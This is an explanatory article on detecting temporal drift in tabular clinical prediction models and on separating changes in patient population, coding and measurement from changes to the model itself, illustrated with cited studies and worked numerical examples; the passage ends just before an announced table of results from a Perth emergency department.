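# Temporal Drift in Tabular Clinical Data: Detecting It and Separating Population Change from Model Change

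## Clinical prediction models and the three things that can change

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the probability of a medical event for one patient. Diagnostic models estimate whether the patient has a condition now, while prognostic models estimate whether something will happen later, such as death after an operation. Doctors use the estimates to assess patients before surgery, plan operations and counsel patients, as Bedford, Redfern and colleagues describe in *Perioperative risk scores* (2024).

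Developers fit a model to records of past patients, and hospitals may then use it for years. During that time, the patients, their treatments, and the diagnosis codes and laboratory tests in their records change. Drift is change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relationship between those data and the outcome. "Shift" is the broader term for any such difference between two datasets, including datasets from two hospitals in the same month. Predicted risks can still look normal long after they have become inaccurate. When predictions no longer match outcomes, the hospital may be seeing different patients, patients with the same records may now have a different chance of the outcome, or somebody may have altered the model.

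### Rows, columns and a fitted function

Tabular data fit in a spreadsheet. Each row is one patient or admission. One column holds the outcome, and the others hold facts such as age, test results and diagnosis codes.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical table, with one row for each of 589,310 visits to an emergency department near Perth, Western Australia, between 2016 and 2023. The columns include age, sex, suburb, means of arrival, presenting complaint, an urgency category from one to five, and the time since the patient's last visit and last admission. The triage nurse's free text supplies vital signs, when the nurse recorded them, and 16 flags for words such as "seizure". The outcome is admission to a ward, which happened in 30.2% of visits. The researchers entered three years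 wherever the date of a last visit was blank and counted transfers to another hospital as admissions, so some of the data reflects their decisions more than facts about patients.

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-IV, a research database with records of more than 40,000 patients at a Boston hospital. Their inputs were age, gender, ethnic group, and codes for diagnoses and procedures. An admission can have many codes, so they grouped the codes into broad chapters and gave each chapter a column of zeros and ones.

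The model is a function, f, that takes the inputs in one row, x, and returns a risk, f(x), between 0 and 1. In logistic regression, f computes a weighted sum of the columns and uses an S-shaped curve to convert it to a value in that range. In XGBoost, the method Williams and colleagues chose, f adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of the trees before it. Training sets the weights or the branches, and a fixed model keeps them unchanged after the hospital begins to use it.

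### Population, relationship and overall frequency

Let X stand for the recorded inputs and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the patient died and 0 if not. P(X) describes how common each combination of inputs is. P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome among patients with the same recorded inputs, and P(Y) is the overall frequency of the outcome. One equation ties them together:

P(Y = 1) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = x) · P(X = x), summed over every combination of inputs x.

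The overall death rate is an average of the groups' death rates, weighted by group size, so it changes only if the group sizes or the groups' death rates change.

A change in P(X) is a population change, or covariate shift in the machine-learning literature. It occurs, for example, when a model trained on elderly patients is used on a younger group. A change in P(Y|X) is a relationship change, or concept shift, as when a new guideline changes the diagnosis for the same findings. A change in P(Y) is a prior shift, as when an outbreak makes a disease far more common. These examples come from *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025).

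The terminology is not settled. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some contradict each other. Several required P(Y|X) to stay the same, but one defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X). Their own definitions require a constant P(Y|X) for covariate shift and a constant P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs among patients with the same outcome, for prior shift. They set aside cases in which both the marginal and conditional distributions change because they considered these rarer and impossible to solve.

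In hospitals, the mixed case is hard to ignore. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) give the example of COVID-19 vaccination, which would make the disease less common and also change the link between infection and death. Their paper, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, reports the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator. The broad definitions above allow for mixed cases, since two or three of them can hold at once.

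Prior shift in the strict sense also causes a relationship change. Suppose the frequency of sepsis rises from 10% to 20%, while the distribution of findings stays the same both in patients who have sepsis and in those who do not. By Bayes' theorem, every patient's odds of sepsis are then multiplied by (0.20/0.80) ÷ (0.10/0.90), which is 2.25. A patient whose findings used to mean a 30% risk now has a risk of 49%. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes more generally that a constant P(X|Y) does not guarantee a constant P(Y|X). Once the new frequency is known, the same multiplication corrects the old predictions, provided P(X|Y) has not changed. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this procedure the Prior Probability Adjuster.

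All these definitions refer to *recorded* inputs, so a change in what staff record can alter both P(X) and P(Y|X) even if patients' health stays the same. Suppose doctors used to order a certain blood test only for very ill patients and now order it for everybody. More patients have a result, which changes P(X), and having one no longer indicates danger, which changes P(Y|X). *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for changes in what staff record and when, and treats them as a combination of covariate and concept shift in the observed data.

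### Measuring how well a model performs

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the model ranks no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks perfectly.

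The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model for the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 in 894 women, yet there were 23% more cancers than predicted. Dividing every prediction by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, even though women at very high risk would then have predicted risks close to zero.

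Calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, is the property that ADNEX partly lacked. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of it:

- Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall rate.
- Weak calibration requires in addition that the predictions are neither too extreme nor too timid on average.
- Moderate calibration requires that, among patients given a risk of 20%, 20% have the outcome, and likewise for every other value.
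- Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of inputs, which they call practically unachievable.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes moderate calibration in one number. The analyst groups patients by predicted risk, finds the absolute difference between mean predicted risk and observed event rate in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. The result depends on how the analyst chooses the groups.

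Brier loss is the mean of (f(x) − y)², where y is the outcome coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. For a patient with true risk p, its expected value splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) + (f(x) − p)².

The first part is chance, which no model with the same inputs can remove and which is largest for patients whose risk is near 50%. The second part is the model's error. Van Calster and colleagues recommend Brier loss for comparing different models on the same dataset. Drift monitoring instead compares one model across different datasets, so the loss can change because the patients have changed.

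In practice, some measures improve while others worsen. Williams and colleagues trained a model on data from 2016–2017 and kept it unchanged over the following six years. Its AUROC rose from 0.860 on the training data to an average of 0.875 in the later years, and its Brier loss improved from 0.129 to 0.119, but its ECE worsened about fourfold, from 0.012 to 0.047.

### An example with two groups of patients

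A small invented example shows how this can happen. A model predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital from age group alone, giving 5% for younger patients and 20% for older ones. At first both predictions are correct, and 70% of patients are younger. Then the share of younger patients falls to 50%. Later a better treatment lowers the older group's true risk to 12%, but the model stays the same throughout. The figures below assume enough patients for chance to be negligible.

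| | At the start | After the mix moves | After the older group's risk falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger / older patients | 70% / 30% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| True risk, younger / older | 5% / 20% | 5% / 20% | 5% / 12% |
| Predicted risk, younger / older | 5% / 20% | 5% / 20% | 5% / 20% |
| Mean predicted risk | 9.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Observed death rate | 9.5% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
| AUROC | 0.683 | 0.671 | 0.613 |
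| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Brier loss | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.080 |

The move to 50/50 is a pure population change. Mean predicted risk rises from 9.5% to 12.5%, the death rate rises with it, and calibration holds because the model predicts the correct risk for each group. Brier loss still gets worse by more than a quarter because there are now more older patients, whose outcomes are harder to predict. Rotalinti and colleagues note that a population change can also alter how many patients cross a treatment threshold without any change in the model's parameters. If this hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it now treats half its patients instead of 30%.

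The death rate has changed, so this is a prior shift in the broad sense. It doesn't meet the strict definition, which requires P(X|Y) to stay fixed, because older patients' share of deaths rose from 63% to 80%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) warns that covariate shift and prior shift can overlap, and separates them by requiring P(X|Y) to change under covariate shift, as it does here. The distinction matters for repair because someone who saw only the higher death rate and applied the Bayes correction would raise the older group's prediction from a correct 20% to about 25%.

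The fall in the older group's risk is a relationship change. Among 1,000 patients, the model predicts 125 deaths, and 85 occur. Neither the inputs nor the predictions have changed. The Brier loss has dropped to slightly below its starting value because outcomes vary less at a risk of 12% than at 20%, and this reduction outweighs the model's new error. Anyone monitoring only the Brier loss would conclude that the model had improved. Comparing death rates at the beginning and the end is little better, since a fall from 9.5% to 8.5% suggests that little has changed.

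The change of mix leaves calibration intact only because this toy model is strongly calibrated, and real models are not. Suppose a larger model predicts a 10% risk for a group of patients. Half have diabetes and a true risk of 15%, and the other half do not have diabetes and have a true risk of 5%. The errors cancel, so the calibration plot looks fine. If patients with diabetes become 80% of the group, 13% of the group will have the outcome, although nobody's risk has changed. If the table records diabetes, this is a population change that exposes an existing error in the model. Otherwise, it is a relationship change, because the same recorded inputs now carry a higher risk.

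### Why a fixed model's reasoning cannot drift

In the example, f(older) stayed at 20% throughout. The US FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational resource, calls a model "locked" if it gives the same output each time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A locked model's function cannot drift, even if the world around it changes.

People do nevertheless speak of drift in a model's logic, behaviour or reasoning, and they can mean three quite different things.

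They may mean that the model's attributions have changed. An attribution measures how much one input contributed to one prediction (SHAP is the usual method for tables). Average attributions depend on which patients come in. Relative to the original mean risk of 9.5%, age contributes −4.5 percentage points to a younger patient's prediction and +10.5 to an older patient's. Its average size therefore rises from 6.3 to 7.5 points when the share of older patients grows, even though f is unchanged. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, observed a small effect of this kind outside medicine, in card-fraud data. Ozechi trained an isolation forest, a detector that looks for transactions a few random splits can separate from the rest, and applied it unchanged to four later periods. Between the first and the last, the top five features' share of total importance fell from 0.18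 to 0.17, and the effective number of features in an explanation rose from 206 to 222.

Or they may mean that the model's logic is unchanged but no longer matches reality, as happened when the older patients' risk fell. EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, is a real example. Bedford and colleagues describe how patients and practice came to differ from those the score was built on, until predicted mortality was more than double the observed figure, even though the score's calculation had not changed.

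Much of the confusion in the literature concerns this second meaning. Rotalinti and colleagues classify concept drift as "model drift" because, they say, it reflects "changes in the model's decision logic". Most of their own examples are changes outside the model, such as revised diagnostic criteria or a new coding system, though they also include a manufacturer's decision to move the threshold for a positive result, which does change the product. Guan and colleagues declare a "model shift" whenever the distribution of a model's outputs changes. But those outputs are f(x), so if f is fixed, their distribution can change only if the distribution of the inputs does. In the two-group example, their test would flag the change in mix, even though the model was still right, and would miss the fall in the older group's risk that made the model wrong. Williams and colleagues use "concept drift" for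 a change in performance, which a population change alone can cause.

In the remaining, literal sense, somebody has retrained, recalibrated or replaced the model, so f is a different function. Only this is model change. The FDA glossary describes continual machine learning this way, with the same inputs possibly giving a different output before and after an update. Ozechi also trained new forests on the later periods and found that explanations made for the old forest described the new ones less faithfully than fresh explanations did. Anyone who has kept the old version can check for model change without waiting for outcomes by running the same rows through both versions. The patients are identical, so any difference in predicted risk comes from the function.

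## How patients, care, coding and measurement change the record

Before a fact about a patient reaches a model, the patient has to seek care, a clinician has to order a test or make a diagnosis, and software has to store the result under a name or code. A change at any of these steps alters the columns. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) groups the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, population and setting, and behaviour. This grouping helps a hospital decide whom to ask when predictions look wrong, but it doesn't identify which distribution has changed. Most of the causes can change both P(X) and P(Y|X).

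### Patients and treatments

The patient mix changes when a hospital merges with another or starts serving a new area. Finlayson and colleagues give the example of an urban hospital that buys rural primary care practices. The columns for age, address and existing illness then hold different values, so P(X) changes.

When the mix of patients changes, P(Y|X) can stay the same unless the new patients differ from earlier ones in ways the table doesn't record. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* describes the "Angelina Jolie effect", in which publicity about a celebrity led more people to refer themselves for genetic testing for breast cancer. If people now come with fewer symptoms and the table has no column for symptoms, women of a given age will have a lower risk than women of the same age in the earlier records.

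The patient mix in a large health system can also be very steady. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, followed a risk score for more than 5 million primary care patients a year in the US Veterans Health Administration. The patients' mean age was 62.1 in every year from 2016 to 2020, and the columns for diagnoses and prescriptions hardly changed. The pandemic instead changed how patients used care, which showed in the columns for office visits, telehealth, hospital stays and laboratory results. Among patients scored in 2018, 3.9% went into hospital or died within 90 days, compared with 3.0% of those scored in 2020. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that patients were healthier, since people also stayed away from hospitals during quarantine. When the researchers retrained the model without the columns that had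 shifted most or were most important to its predictions, its performance drifted just as much.

New treatments mainly change P(Y|X), because they lower the risk for patients with the same recorded inputs. The supplement cites an English study in which predictions of cardiovascular disease became miscalibrated over time. The best explanation was the spread of statins, which lower cholesterol. Statins also change the inputs. A patient with a normal cholesterol result may now be someone who had high cholesterol for decades, and the model cannot distinguish that patient from one whose cholesterol was always normal unless the table records the prescription.

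A more abrupt case occurred at the University of Michigan Hospital, which used a model from the record-system vendor Epic to alert staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attribute the alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics during the pandemic, and also write that the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis had changed. The first explanation is a population change and the second is a relationship change, but their letter has no figures showing how much each contributed. The explanation about fever is plausible even without figures, because a new virus was causing many of the fevers, so a fever was weaker evidence of bacterial sepsis than it had been in the training data.

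### Laboratory tests and blank cells

A laboratory can replace an assay, the chemical procedure behind a test, without renaming the column that stores the results. One example is the test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Finlayson and colleagues note that older troponin tests were positive almost only in heart attacks, while high-sensitivity versions are positive in many other conditions. After the replacement, more patients test positive, which changes P(X), and a positive result implies a lower chance of a heart attack than before, which changes P(Y|X).

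A change of troponin assay can alter a patient's care under T-MACS, a decision aid for suspected heart attacks in Greater Manchester. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the T-MACS formula. The log-odds of a heart attack start at −4.766 and rise by 0.089 for each unit of troponin. A patient with a reading of 5 and none of the formula's six other warning signs has a predicted risk of 1.3%. If a new assay read 10 units higher on the same blood, the predicted risk would be 3.1%. T-MACS classes patients below 2% as very low risk and suitable for immediate discharge, so the change of assay alone would keep this patient in the emergency department.

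Many cells in a clinical table are blank, and the blanks carry information. A blood pressure reading exists only if somebody decided to take it, as *Possible Sources of Bias in Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data Use* points out, and clinicians test sick people more. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists rated class 4 for health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those rated class 1, the healthiest.

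The hour of a test also matters. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that staff take routine samples in the early morning so that results are ready for the ward round, and that a sample taken at another hour often means somebody was worried. The Finlayson supplement cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order contributed more to a model's predictions than the result did.

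Developers decide how a model treats missing values, and their choices differ even within one model. The veterans' score has a separate category for patients with no result in the past year for albumin, a blood protein, but it groups patients whose pulse is unknown with those who have a normal rate of 60 to 90 beats a minute. The score therefore treated a veteran who missed both measurements in 2020 as untested for albumin but as having a normal pulse.

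A model can overestimate risk when a selective blood test becomes routine. Suppose doctors at a hospital order a lactate test for one patient in five, and 10% of those patients die, compared with 1% of the rest. A model whose only input is whether a patient was tested will predict those two risks. The hospital then adds lactate to the standard tests for every admission. Every patient is now tested, so the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, while the true death rate is still 2.8%. A model that also uses the lactate value would do better, but Finlayson and colleagues warn that routine order sets can inflate risk scores in this way.

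### A new record system

In 2008 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose records make up the MIMIC databases, replaced its intensive care record system, CareVue, with MetaVision. Heart rate was item 211 in CareVue and became item 220045 in MetaVision. A table with one column per item number therefore has two heart-rate columns, one that stops in 2008 and another with no earlier values.

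Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured how this affected models. The public version of MIMIC-III, the database for that period, has scrambled dates, so the researchers got permission to use the true years. They used the first 24 hours of data from 21,877 first stays in intensive care to predict death there. They handled missing values in a common way, carrying the last value forward and adding one column for whether anyone took the measurement that hour and another for the time since the last measurement. After the switch, the old columns looked as if nobody had checked the patient's heart rate.

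The largest drop in AUROC was 0.29, for a random forest. Most models didn't recover quickly when retrained every year on all earlier records, because those records were mostly in the old format. One neural network designed to handle missing data began to recover after about two years of new records.

The researchers then had clinical experts sort the 181 item numbers into 68 categories, with a single category for heart rate across both systems. The largest loss fell to 0.06. Since the patients and their outcomes were the same in both analyses, most of the original loss came from how the table stored the measurements. Some of the improvement may have come from filling gaps, because grouping also reduced the share of missing values from over 90% to 78%. Compressing the columns automatically, without clinical expertise, did not solve the problem.

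### From ICD-9 to ICD-10

On 1 October 2015, US hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10, the ninth and tenth revisions of the International Classification of Diseases, to code diagnoses. ICD-9 had about 13,000 codes and ICD-10 about 68,000, though the totals depend on the edition. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) reports 14,567 valid codes in 2015 and 71,486 in 2017. Only about 5% of the old codes have a one-to-one equivalent, so a model with raw codes as columns would lose nearly all its diagnosis inputs overnight.

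Developers usually avoid this with a grouper, software that collapses codes into broader categories. Ellis and colleagues tested whether the categories stayed comparable, using insurance claims from an average of 22 million privately insured Americans a month between 2010 and 2017. They fitted a line to each category's monthly rate, allowing for a jump in October 2015. None of the World Health Organization's 19 broad chapters jumped by 20% or more. In the finer groupers that insurers and researchers use, about one category in six jumped or dropped by at least that much. In the grouper used to set payments under the Affordable Care Act, the recorded rate of heart attacks rose by 131.5% and that of diabetes with chronic complications by 92.4%, while the rate of completed pregnancies with complications fell by 54.5%.

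The diabetes figure comes from a difference in how ICD-9 and ICD-10 code low blood sugar in people with diabetes. Under ICD-9, a doctor could enter separate codes for diabetes and low blood sugar, and the grouper might not connect them. ICD-10 has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, which the grouper counts as a complication. After the switch, the number of people per 10,000 with a code for diabetes with chronic complications in a given month rose from about 28 to about 53, while the number with a code for diabetes without complications fell from about 117 to about 94.

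The table below shows how this would affect a fixed model that predicts hospital admission from the category alone. The example treats the two categories as separate groups and moves 25 people from uncomplicated to complicated. The invented admission risks are 20% for people already coded as complicated, 8% for the 25 who move, and an average of 5% for everyone who starts in the uncomplicated category, including those 25.

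| Per 10,000 people | Before the switch | After the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coded with complications | 28 | 53 |
| True risk in that category | 20% | 14% |
| Coded without complications | 117 | 92 |
| True risk in that category | 5% | 4% |
| Admissions the model predicts | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| Admissions observed | 11.5 | 11.5 |

The model predicts a third too many admissions, even though nobody's health has changed. Risk has fallen in both categories because the people who moved were sicker than the rest of their old category but healthier than those already in the new one. Cancer doctors call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes the classic case, in which more sensitive diagnostic tools move patients between disease stages without any change in their condition.

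Fernández-Narro and colleagues looked for the coding change in MIMIC-IV with a method that plots each year of data as a point on a map. Their data covered 239,246 admissions from 2008 to 2019 in 61 columns, with the codes already grouped into broad chapters. They first reduced the columns to three dimensions with a technique that accepts both numbers and categories. They then estimated how each year's patients were distributed over those dimensions and measured how much the distributions differed between each pair of years. They placed the years on the map so that the distances between points matched those differences as closely as possible. On such a map, gradual drift appears as a trail, a sudden change as a gap and seasonal variation as a loop. When applied to P(X), the method needs neither a model nor outcomes.

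The years fell into two clusters, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019. The researchers also trained separate models for each of the 12 years and tested every model on every year. Most measures were better when the training and test years were on the same side of the code change. When the researchers clustered the years by the random forests' recall (the share of deaths the models flagged), the split came between 2013 and 2014. This grouping matched the first for 11 of the 12 years (Fisher exact test, P = 0.02).

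That P value is weaker evidence than it looks because the test treats the years as independent. Neighbouring years resemble each other, so two unrelated trends could easily split near the middle of the same period. MIMIC-IV also omits exact admission years, and the researchers' estimates can be off by a year in either direction. They acknowledge that this may make the break look sharper than it was. The three dimensions capture only 15.16% of the variance in the columns. But the main conclusions held when the researchers used the original three-year groups, and a different compression method gave the same two clusters.

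Coding is the most likely explanation, given how the individual columns changed. After the switch, the chapter "Other procedures" shrank and "Imaging" grew, as one would expect if ICD-10 had redistributed the codes, while the death rate stayed stable. The link between some chapters and death also changed. The researchers call this a "genuine concept shift", which is accurate in that the same recorded chapter now indicates a different risk. Relabelling alone can cause such a shift, as in the diabetes example, so the shift is not evidence that any disease became more or less deadly.

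An earlier investigation by the health news outlet STAT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tied the code change to a much larger loss. For its technical supplement, *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues built sepsis models from the published input lists of two commercial tools, because the tools were not public. They trained the models on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008–2010 and tested them on later periods. One model was a recurrent neural network, which processes the hours of a stay in sequence, and it used the inputs of Epic's tool. Its AUROC fell from 0.729 to 0.525 in 2017–2019, barely better than chance. The AUROC of a similar network using age and six vital signs, the inputs of a tool from the company Dascena, fell only from 0.723 to 0.707.

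When the researchers removed the nine diagnosis columns and retrained the Epic-style network, it still reached 0.671 in the last period. They concluded that the code change was a major cause of the decline. That is convincing for the network, but the logistic regression they trained on the same inputs fell about as much without the diagnosis columns (from 0.715 to 0.633) as with them (from 0.706 to 0.626), so something else was causing its decline.

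### When the outcome changes its meaning

The way sepsis is recorded may be part of the explanation. No single test establishes sepsis, so Yang and colleagues used a published definition that combines a worsening organ-failure score with suspected infection. Infection counts as suspected from the time when staff both order antibiotics and take a sample for microbiology, so the recorded outcome depends on how staff take samples.

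By 2017–2019 staff were taking fewer samples in the first ten hours of a stay, and average recorded onset had moved from 9 hours to 12. Between the first and last periods the number of swabs fell by 57% and screens for the resistant bacterium MRSA by 86%. Blood cultures fell by only 16% and urine samples rose by 6%, so a smaller number of patients cannot be the whole explanation. Antibiotic use hardly changed. Most likely, infections occurred no later than before but staff confirmed them later, which changes P(Y|X) for a model that predicts onset within a set number of hours. Clinicians told the investigators that the hospital's acquisitions and partnerships had changed its mix of patients, which in turn changed its sampling habits. If they were right, a population change led to a measurement change, which then altered the recorded outcome.

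Payment rules can have the same effect. According to a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, recorded severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately after the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, while reported mortality among sepsis patients fell. Hospitals had probably begun to give the label to milder cases. For a model that predicts sepsis, both P(Y) and P(Y|X) rise. For a model that predicts death and has sepsis as an input, the sepsis column is positive more often, but a positive value indicates a lower risk of death than before.

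Professional bodies also redefine diseases. The fifth edition of the US psychiatric manual, DSM-5, merged autism and Asperger syndrome into a single diagnosis, autism spectrum disorder, so a model trained on the older labels predicts diagnoses that the manual no longer uses.

### Alerts that change the outcomes they predict

Using a model can change the data recorded afterwards. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, which can prevent the drop in blood pressure. If the model gives 100 patients a 40% risk each and treatment halves that risk, about 20 of them will develop low blood pressure, and the model will appear to have predicted twice the true risk.

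Balcarcel and colleagues call this "model drift". It is a relationship change, because patients with the same inputs now receive different care. Retraining on the new records would make the model underestimate these patients' risk without early treatment. It would predict 20%, and if that were too low to trigger a warning, doctors would stop giving them early treatment and the risk would return to 40%.

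The feedback can also confirm a prediction. In another of their scenarios, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't receive ECMO and dies. Retraining on such deaths lowers the prediction for the next transplant patient to 0%, and the records will never show whether ECMO would have worked.

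Once a model influences treatment, its performance measures can be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies cases in which a model discriminates well after deployment and still causes harm. It also notes that worse discrimination can be a sign of benefit, because successful treatment brings the outcomes of high-risk patients closer to everyone else's and makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

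How often this happens in hospitals is unclear, because the evidence is mostly theory and constructed examples. Reynard and colleagues state that using T-MACS changes both the patient mix and the link between predictors and outcomes, but their statement comes from a study protocol, written before any results. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend randomly assigning some hospital units to use a model and others to go without it. Outcomes in the units without the model show what happens when nobody acts on the predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a less demanding check, which is to set aside a batch of cases at regular intervals and test whether predictions are still influencing outcomes.

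### Telling a coding change from a population change

Without outcomes, an analyst would mistake the change in the diabetes table for an influx of sicker patients, because the complicated category has nearly doubled and mean predicted risk has risen by a third. Outcomes would rule out sicker patients as the sole explanation, but they may arrive months later. Even then, they would show only that the model was overpredicting, which a better treatment could have caused.

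Ellis and colleagues had better evidence. The enrollees' average age, sex ratio, insurance type and share living in California did not jump in October 2015, and neither did the share with at least one diagnosis. Those columns don't depend on which codes a hospital uses for a disease. The researchers also ran different groupers on the same claims. Heart attacks more than doubled in one and showed no meaningful change in another, a difference that a real increase in heart attacks could not explain. Counts of individual codes showed that the first grouper had just begun to include non-STEMI, a common type of heart attack that the other already included.

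Timing also helped, because 99.8% of diagnoses used the new codes in the first month. But the pandemic caused abrupt changes too, and some coding changes are gradual. Doctors rarely used some of the new, more specific codes in 2015 and 2016, then took them up in 2017. On a monthly chart, that looks like a disease slowly becoming more common.

Software settings sometimes explain a change in recorded diagnoses. *Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2019) followed eight groups of mental health diagnoses in ten US health systems with more than 8 million members. Seven groups showed no abrupt change when the codes changed. The eighth, psychosis other than schizophrenia, fell from 48 to 33 patients per 100,000 a month. The fall was about 30% at some sites and 60% at others, and was largest among people aged 65 and over. A real decline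 in psychosis would be very unlikely to begin in the same month everywhere and differ so much between sites.

The researchers then examined the search tool in which doctors type a term and pick a diagnosis. At a site with a large fall, 31 phrases had led to the old code for unspecified psychosis. Eleven contained "confusion" and five contained "dementia". After the switch, phrases with those words led to other codes or to none. At the site with the smallest fall, 13 of the 14 phrases contained "psychosis", so fewer were likely to stop leading to a psychosis code. Older patients with confusion had probably been receiving a psychosis code by default. The researchers present this as a hypothesis because they compared the phrases at only two sites and did not check diagnoses against patients' notes.

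A hospital can do this kind of investigation only if it has kept its old mapping tables and a dated list of changes. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that IT departments flag every institution-wide change upstream of a model, and that clinicians report new note templates and changes in how they collect data. Without such records, even a clear statistical difference can be impossible to interpret. *Adaptive Bayesian Partner Selection for Federated Clinical Centers* (2026) compares vital signs in MIMIC-IV between 2008–2010 and 2020–2022 and presents the differences as evidence of concept drift. The difference in mean heart rate was small but highly statistically significant (P = 5×10⁻⁸), and the spread of respiratory rates had also changed. These are changes in P(X), and the comparison does not test whether the relationship between vital signs and any outcome changed. The paper attributes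 the change in respiratory rates to "a change in charting or patient mix", but vital signs alone cannot show which.

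## How much performance is lost over years, and what updating restores

Developers rarely revise a clinical prediction model once doctors are using it. EuroSCORE, a heart-surgery score from 1999, came to predict more than twice the observed mortality, but its successor, EuroSCORE II, did not appear until 2012. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues warn in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) that a model can mislead doctors during such a gap without anybody checking it. The loss in performance varies widely between hospitals and outcomes, and also depends on what researchers compare the old model with.

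### Measuring decay

Researchers usually test a clinical model on randomly chosen patients from the same years as its training data. Such a test cannot reveal decay, because the model was trained on data from every year in the test. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) found that none of the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health took time into account when testing a model.

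In Zhou and colleagues' method, EMDOT, the analyst trains a model on records up to a chosen date, tests it on every later period, then repeats the process with later dates. They applied it to six sources of medical data, including US cancer registries, COVID-19 cases, intensive care records and the waiting list for liver transplants. Scores from random splits were mostly higher than those of any model a hospital could have deployed at the time.

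If an old model's score falls in such a series of tests, the model may be out of date, or the newer patients may simply be harder to predict. Two differences help to tell these apart:

fall in score = (old model on old data) − (old model on new data)

staleness = (new model on new data) − (old model on new data)

Unlike the fall in score, which compares one model on two sets of patients, staleness compares two models on the same patients, so patients who are hard to predict lower both models' scores. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) call a prediction task (one outcome in one year for one group of patients) non-stationary if its staleness is above zero.

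In the earlier example with two age groups, the AUROC fell from 0.683 to 0.671 when the share of older patients grew. A model trained on the new mix would have learned the same two risks, 5% and 20%, so the old model's staleness was zero.

Ji and colleagues calculated both differences for 1,010 tasks. The fall in score flagged 72 tasks, 35 of which were not stale, and missed 61 of the 98 stale tasks. One false alarm concerned a blood test for slow clotting. The 2017 model did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did no better that year. One missed task was predicting who would have a colonoscopy in 2020, when the share of patients having one fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but far lower than a model trained on 2020 data.

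Staleness also depends on the score used to measure it. In the two-group example, after the older group's risk fell to 12%, a new model would have predicted 5% for younger patients and 12% for older ones, while the old model predicted 5% and 20%. Both models rank older patients above younger ones, so both have an AUROC of 0.613, and staleness measured by AUROC is zero. The new model is better on Brier loss, at 0.077 against 0.080. Ji and colleagues used the AUROC, so they did not count any model that still ranked patients correctly but gave them the wrong risks.

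### Six years in an Australian emergency department

The Perth emergency department study by Williams and colleagues allows both comparisons. The researchers trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested it quarter by quarter on the 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. They started two other models the same way but retrained one every quarter and the other every six months, each time adding the newest visits to the training data and keeping all the old ones. The later columns of the table are averages over the six years of tests.

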